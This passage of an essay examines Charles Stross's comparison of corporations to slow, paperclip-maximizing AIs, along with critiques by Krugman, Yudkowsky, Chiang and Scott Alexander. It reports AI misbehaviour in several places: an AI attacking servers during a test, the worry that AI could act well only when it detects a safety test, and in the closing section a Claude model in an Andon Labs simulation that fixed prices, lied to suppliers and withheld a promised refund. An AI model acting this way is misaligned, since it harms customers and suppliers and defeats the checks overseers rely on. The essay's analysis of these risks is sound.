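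Both may be right that the machine was not conscious, but the owners of the damaged systems still had to deal with an attack that no person had ordered. Stross thought that a machine without its own motivations would stay obedient, but a machine can cause harm while pursuing a goal that its makers gave it. Setting difficult tasks and trusting the test's containment was enough to lead to the attack, even without self-destructive impulses on the companies' part.

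Stross remains unimpressed by generative AI. Around the end of 2024, he appears to have posted that a *WIRED* forecast that generative AI would crash in 2025 was more optimistic than his own expectations. He saw value in AI that analyses large amounts of data, but little in programs that generate text. A crash would be weak evidence about the singularity either way, since the internet carried on without difficulty after the dot-com crash, in which Stross lost a job in 2000.

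In the summer of 2026, Stross explained why he doesn't use AI when he writes. He said that if he discussed an outline with a chatbot, its next version might learn his unpublished idea from the conversation and offer something similar to someone else. The source for this is *Two Sci-Fi Authors Just Explained* (2026) by Writeo, a company that sells writing software.

He also sees no reason to think that language models are sentient. In a passage quoted in *August 2026 AI links*, he calls them "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment" that cannot connect their text to the real world. People imagine a mind behind the words because their ancestors evolved to look for intentions everywhere. For example, someone who finds lion droppings and no gazelles should assume there is a lion. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed the same habit in the 1960s, when people confided in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot.

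Stross is right that a program can sound like a person without being one. But he goes too far when he says that language models have no way to connect text with the world. An agent that runs a command and reads the result has at least a narrow connection with the world. Whether the agent feels anything is a separate question, and breaking into a server is no evidence that it does.

Embodiment was already central to Stross's case in 2011, when he used it to argue that human-level AI was unlikely. One participant in that year's discussion suspected that a conversational AI would be of little use unless it first spent a long time learning about the world around it. Language models learned mostly from text and became useful anyway. In 2026 he uses their lack of a body to argue that they aren't sentient. That claim is easier to defend, but it is much less informative about what they will be able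 to do.

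## Corporations as slow AI

In December 2017 Stross gave the keynote *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2017) at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He called transhumanism a Christian heresy and said he saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. But he described corporations as very old, very slow AIs, which he said had arrived "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844".

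In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let people register a company as a separate legal person for a fee. Stross doesn't explain why he mentions 1553, but in that year London merchants paid for the voyage that led to the Muscovy Company, one of the first English joint-stock companies.

His argument runs as follows:

1. A corporation is artificial, but the law treats it as a person, and it acts in pursuit of goals.
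2. It replaces its people much as a body replaces its cells. Even the chief executive is dispensable, as Harvey Weinstein had found out two months earlier.
3. Whatever it sells, it has to bring in money, or it goes bust or a bigger company swallows it.
4. If it can make more money by changing the rules than by selling things, it will lobby for new rules or bribe somebody to make them.

Stross compares a corporation's need for money to the paperclip maximizer, a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever that does to the people who built it. Elon Musk had been warning the public about such machines, and Stross thought he should have looked at his own companies first. Stross called Tesla a battery maximizer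 and SpaceX an orbital payload maximizer, both built to maximize the return to shareholders even if they overheat the planet.

The comparison between companies and a paperclip-making AI is inconsistent about the role of revenue. The imaginary AI values paperclips for their own sake and would collect money or electricity only to make more of them. But Stross also says that revenue is to a company what breathing is to a mammal, which would make revenue equivalent to the electricity, not the paperclips. Mammals don't try to breathe as much as possible, and a company that needed money only to survive could stop when it had enough.

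One explanation of why large companies don't stop appears in Salon (2026). A share is a claim on future earnings, so when a company runs out of room to grow, investors cut its shares to a fraction of their old price. A standard formula gives an idea of how far they might fall. If a share will pay a dividend D next year, the dividend then grows at a rate g for ever, and investors want a return of r, the share is worth

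P = D / (r − g)

With a dividend of $1 and a required return of 8%, a share is worth $50 if investors expect growth of 6%, but only about $17 if they expect 2%. If expectations fall from 6% to 2%, shareholders, including any executives paid in shares, lose two-thirds of their money even if the company keeps every customer. This pressure to grow comes from the stock market rather than the law. The American law professor Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that directors are largely free to pursue other aims, and a family firm that never sells its shares is under much less pressure.

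### Cars, regulators and advertising

Stross's main example is the car. Mass motoring needs petrol stations and pipelines, which need access to oil, and he links that need to the occupation of Iraq. Mass motoring also brings laws against jaywalking and sprawling towns where buses and trams work badly. In Britain, many branch railways closed in the 1960s under a transport minister, Ernest Marples, who was making a fortune from shares in a motorway construction company. Stross says that the car industry forms an ecosystem of paperclip maximizers with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, rather than being one by itself, and that about 1.25 million people a year die on the roads as a side effect.

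He also admits that regulators have made cars much safer. Cars didn't come with seat belts as standard in the 1950s or crumple zones in the 1970s, and American road deaths per mile driven fell by more than three-quarters between the mid-1960s and the year of his talk. This doesn't fit the paperclip story, in which nobody can make the machine adopt safety measures.

Stross answers that regulation often fails. Regulators need experts, most experts come from the industry, and they may keep helping their old colleagues. He cites Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer who, as head of the American communications regulator, had just voted to stop requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Regulators can also be too slow. European rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, took effect in 2011, when advertisers could already track people without cookies.

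Stross thinks the worst mistake was letting advertising pay for the web from 1995 onwards. Advertisers compete for limited attention, since nobody has more than 168 hours a week, and most advertisements bore most people. It is therefore profitable to learn who each person is and show them whatever they can't ignore. People notice horrors at least as readily as pleasant things, which is why traffic slows beside an accident. Software that selects for attention may therefore show people a public hanging rather than a couple kissing, although nobody at the company running it chose hangings. This is a better example of a goal that nobody chose than anything in his history of the car.

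Stross ended with four forecasts of how machine learning would be misused: propaganda aimed at individual voters, fake video, apps that adjust themselves to be as addictive as possible, and a location-based game that gathers its players into a violent mob. He expected that by 2027 nobody would be able to trust a video without a cryptographic signature. The technology for this existed by 2025, when anyone could make a convincing fake video by typing a description.

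Stross's example for propaganda was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed it could find voters' weak spots in their Facebook data. The first reader to comment on the talk asked whether the firm was any good, and Stross replied that the real thing would arrive soon enough. Chatbots have since proved persuasive, but in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues their success depended heavily on how many checkable claims they made.

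The developer of the mob game in Stross's last forecast hates nobody and only wants people to keep playing. Another reader objected that a company has no reason to want violence, so the developer would have to be a Nazi. Something rather close to Stross's idea happened in 2021, when Citizen, an American crime-alert app, broadcast the photograph of a man it wrongly suspected of starting a fire in Los Angeles and offered $30,000 for information leading to his arrest. The company wanted more users, as Stross would have predicted, but leaked messages showed that a person was giving the orders: the chief executive was urging his staff on.

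### Aliens, capital and kleptocrats

Stross had been working on the idea since 2010, when he wrote a blog post called "Invaders from Mars", which *Corperate Sociopathy and Utopia* (2010) reprints. The post offered an "admittedly whimsical" hypothesis for why voters feel powerless, concluding that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion" by corporations. American courts began treating corporations as people in the nineteenth century, and the United States later exported the model. Stross called corporations hive organisms that pursue growth and profit and avoid pain, by which he meant lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. He also thought they had no patriotism. Ireland, for example, was then making brutal budget cuts but left corporation tax alone so that multinationals wouldn't leave.

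The post describes corporations as potentially immortal, with an average life of about thirty years. In the 2017 talk, Stross said that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, now lasts less than twenty years. Index figures are a poor measure of how long companies survive, because companies also leave an index when they merge or shrink. Taken at face value, the figures mean that many employees will outlive their employer.

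Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, liked the post but thought it was really about capitalism. In Marx's account, money is exchanged for goods in order to make more money, and the capitalist is little more than a conduit for this process. Frase added that since people created this system, a robot takeover would be a better comparison than an invasion from space. Stross had also switched to the robot comparison by 2017.

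If corporate personhood is the problem, legislators could address it by limiting the rights of corporations, but partnerships would still behave in much the same way if the cause is competition for profit. Neither diagnosis covers organisations without shareholders, such as the Soviet ministries that drained most of the Aral Sea to water cotton and meet their production targets. When any large organisation rewards people for meeting a target, they can lose sight of why it was set.

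Krugman rejected the idea of the hive. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010), he blamed the financial crisis on "avaricious individuals exploiting corporate forms to enrich themselves". They often ruined their companies, including Lehman Brothers and AIG. A corporation able to protect itself would have stopped them. A Futurismic reader compared a corporation to a car, because the police arrest the driver after a crash, and warned that talk of a corporate will gives executives an excuse. Marples fits Krugman's view better than Stross's, since his fortune was his own.

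Krugman explains looting well, but he is less convincing about harm that continues for decades under successive managers. If the head of a tobacco company in the 1960s had wanted to stop selling cigarettes, the board would have found someone willing to keep selling them. Stross's description of the corporation as a hive is fair in cases like this, where replacing the people changes nothing.

### What a company can and can't do

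Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, also argued that corporations are artificial intelligences. A corporation gathers information, has goals, makes plans and acts on them, so it meets a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. It is artificial because the state creates it through a legal agreement. Kuipers adds that it probably isn't conscious. His argument works, but it also applies to universities, armies and football clubs, so classing them all as AIs doesn't show how capable or dangerous any of them is.

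Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on Arbital, compares the abilities of the two. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on different parts at once. But Microsoft's whole staff couldn't have beaten the world champion at Go in 2010, because together they would have played only about as well as their best player. In chess, Garry Kasparov once beat "the World", a large online team that voted on its moves. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so employees can often see a better plan than the one their company is following.

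A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff and cannot redesign their brains. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post that accepts the comparison with AI, says today's corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Bostrom's three types of superintelligence (speed, quality and collective) and finds that corporations come close only to the collective type.

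A corporation's staff can also refuse orders. Yudkowsky points out that even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to becoming paperclips. Employees also have their own interests, and one who murdered a rival's chief executive would bear most of the legal risk and get little of the benefit. Corporations also face governments and other corporations with people just as clever as their own, while a machine far enough ahead might have no equals.

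Volkswagen offers evidence for both Stross and Yudkowsky. In 2015 the company admitted fitting about eleven million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only while they ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In *Dude you broke the future* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion of the talk, a commenter objected that corporations, unlike a paperclip maximizer, respond to outside feedback. Volkswagen did respond to feedback, by deceiving the people who collected it. AI researchers worry that an AI system could likewise behave well only when it detects a safety test.

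But other people could still catch Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads, an engineer pleaded guilty and helped the prosecutors, and the chief executive resigned. The affair cost the company more than €30 billion, but it still makes cars. German law allows a court to dissolve a company whose managers endanger the public by breaking the law, but Volkswagen employed about 600,000 people, and closing it would have punished nearly all of them for something they hadn't done.

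Corporations can therefore show something about how AI might go wrong. A target that is easy to measure replaces the real aim, and the system then learns to fool whoever is checking. Corporations are a much worse guide to how far AI might go, because Volkswagen's engineer could confess and its managers could fear prison. If the people inside corporations are part of the reason corporations have been bearable, then the fact that corporations have made humanity much richer despite their bad goals doesn't imply that AI with bad goals might do the same. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the transcript of a video by Robert Miles, describes people who make this optimistic inference.

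### Is fear of AI a distraction?

Shortly before Stross's talk, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the same comparison and used it to dismiss the danger from AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wonders why a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. He calls the missing ability insight. He says corporations lack it too, because capitalism doesn't reward their leaders for using their own. He concludes that technologists are sincerely afraid, but of "a devil in their own image". When a reader asked which writer had copied the other, Stross answered that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk.

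The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines would have a lot in common, since both optimise for one thing and ignore the rest of what people value. But he argued that this doesn't show such machines will never be built, just as a fusion power plant's similarity to a star doesn't show that engineers will never build the plant. He also pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the fear of superintelligent AI before Silicon Valley's billionaires adopted it.

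Chiang's example also undermines his argument. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, as Alexander says, but the company has no incentive to act on it. If an organisation full of insightful people can behave without insight, an intelligent machine may do so too. A strawberry-picking AI could understand exactly what its makers meant and still keep planting strawberries.

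Stross is more careful and, as one of Alexander's readers noticed, doesn't use the likeness between corporations and AI to prove that AI is harmless. He did call Musk's alarm about AI "mirror-blind", and Boing Boing (2017) reported him as saying that technology executives project their fear of their own companies onto computers. But he rejects the singularity on other grounds, mainly its resemblance to a religion, and uses the history of corporations to forecast what AI will do.

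Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of superintelligence draws attention away from present harm in "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025), using experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophes made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias and misinformation, and the immediate harms remained their greater concern. The experiments measured opinions, so they can't rule out that a legislature with little time would neglect one problem for the other.

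The two worries also overlap, since corporations are building the AI. Anyone who agrees with Stross that corporations put growth before everything else has another reason to worry about the machines they make. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, about an article for the American socialist magazine, urges the left to take the subject seriously so that it can have some influence over it.

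### When the staff are software

Much of Yudkowsky's case that corporations are relatively safe depends on their employees, who do sometimes stop them. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against its work on software to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In *How to Think About AI Before It's Too Late*, Cory Doctorow tells the journalist Charlie Warzel that bosses are troubled by their dependence on workers, because a business carries on as usual when the boss stays at home but stops when the workers do. In the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast *Enshittification*, he discusses AI as the fantasy of being a boss without workers.

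If the fantasy came true, a company could think faster than people, copy its best worker as often as it liked and employ nobody who might refuse orders or testify against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that institutions look after people partly because they need them.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and a testing company called Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, but it ran the shop badly and lost about a fifth of its original $1,000. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let the staff talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic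 suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please its customers.

Later that year Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Most of the weekly losses stopped, though Cash contributed little, since it approved about eight requests for leniency towards customers for each one it refused. Bureaucratic procedures helped more, as they do in human companies. For example, the shopkeeper had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

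Andon Labs got a very different result in February 2026, when it told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a year of running a simulated vending business. The model made more money than any earlier one, but it also fixed prices with competing AI shopkeepers, lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in a real shop.

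The newer model was more capable, so the instruction can't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it. To that extent, an AI manager may be easier to correct than Volkswagen was, because the owner can read and rewrite the instruction. The owner also decides how ruthless the instruction should be, though, and will be tempted to make it ruthless if investors are about to cut the share price by two-thirds.
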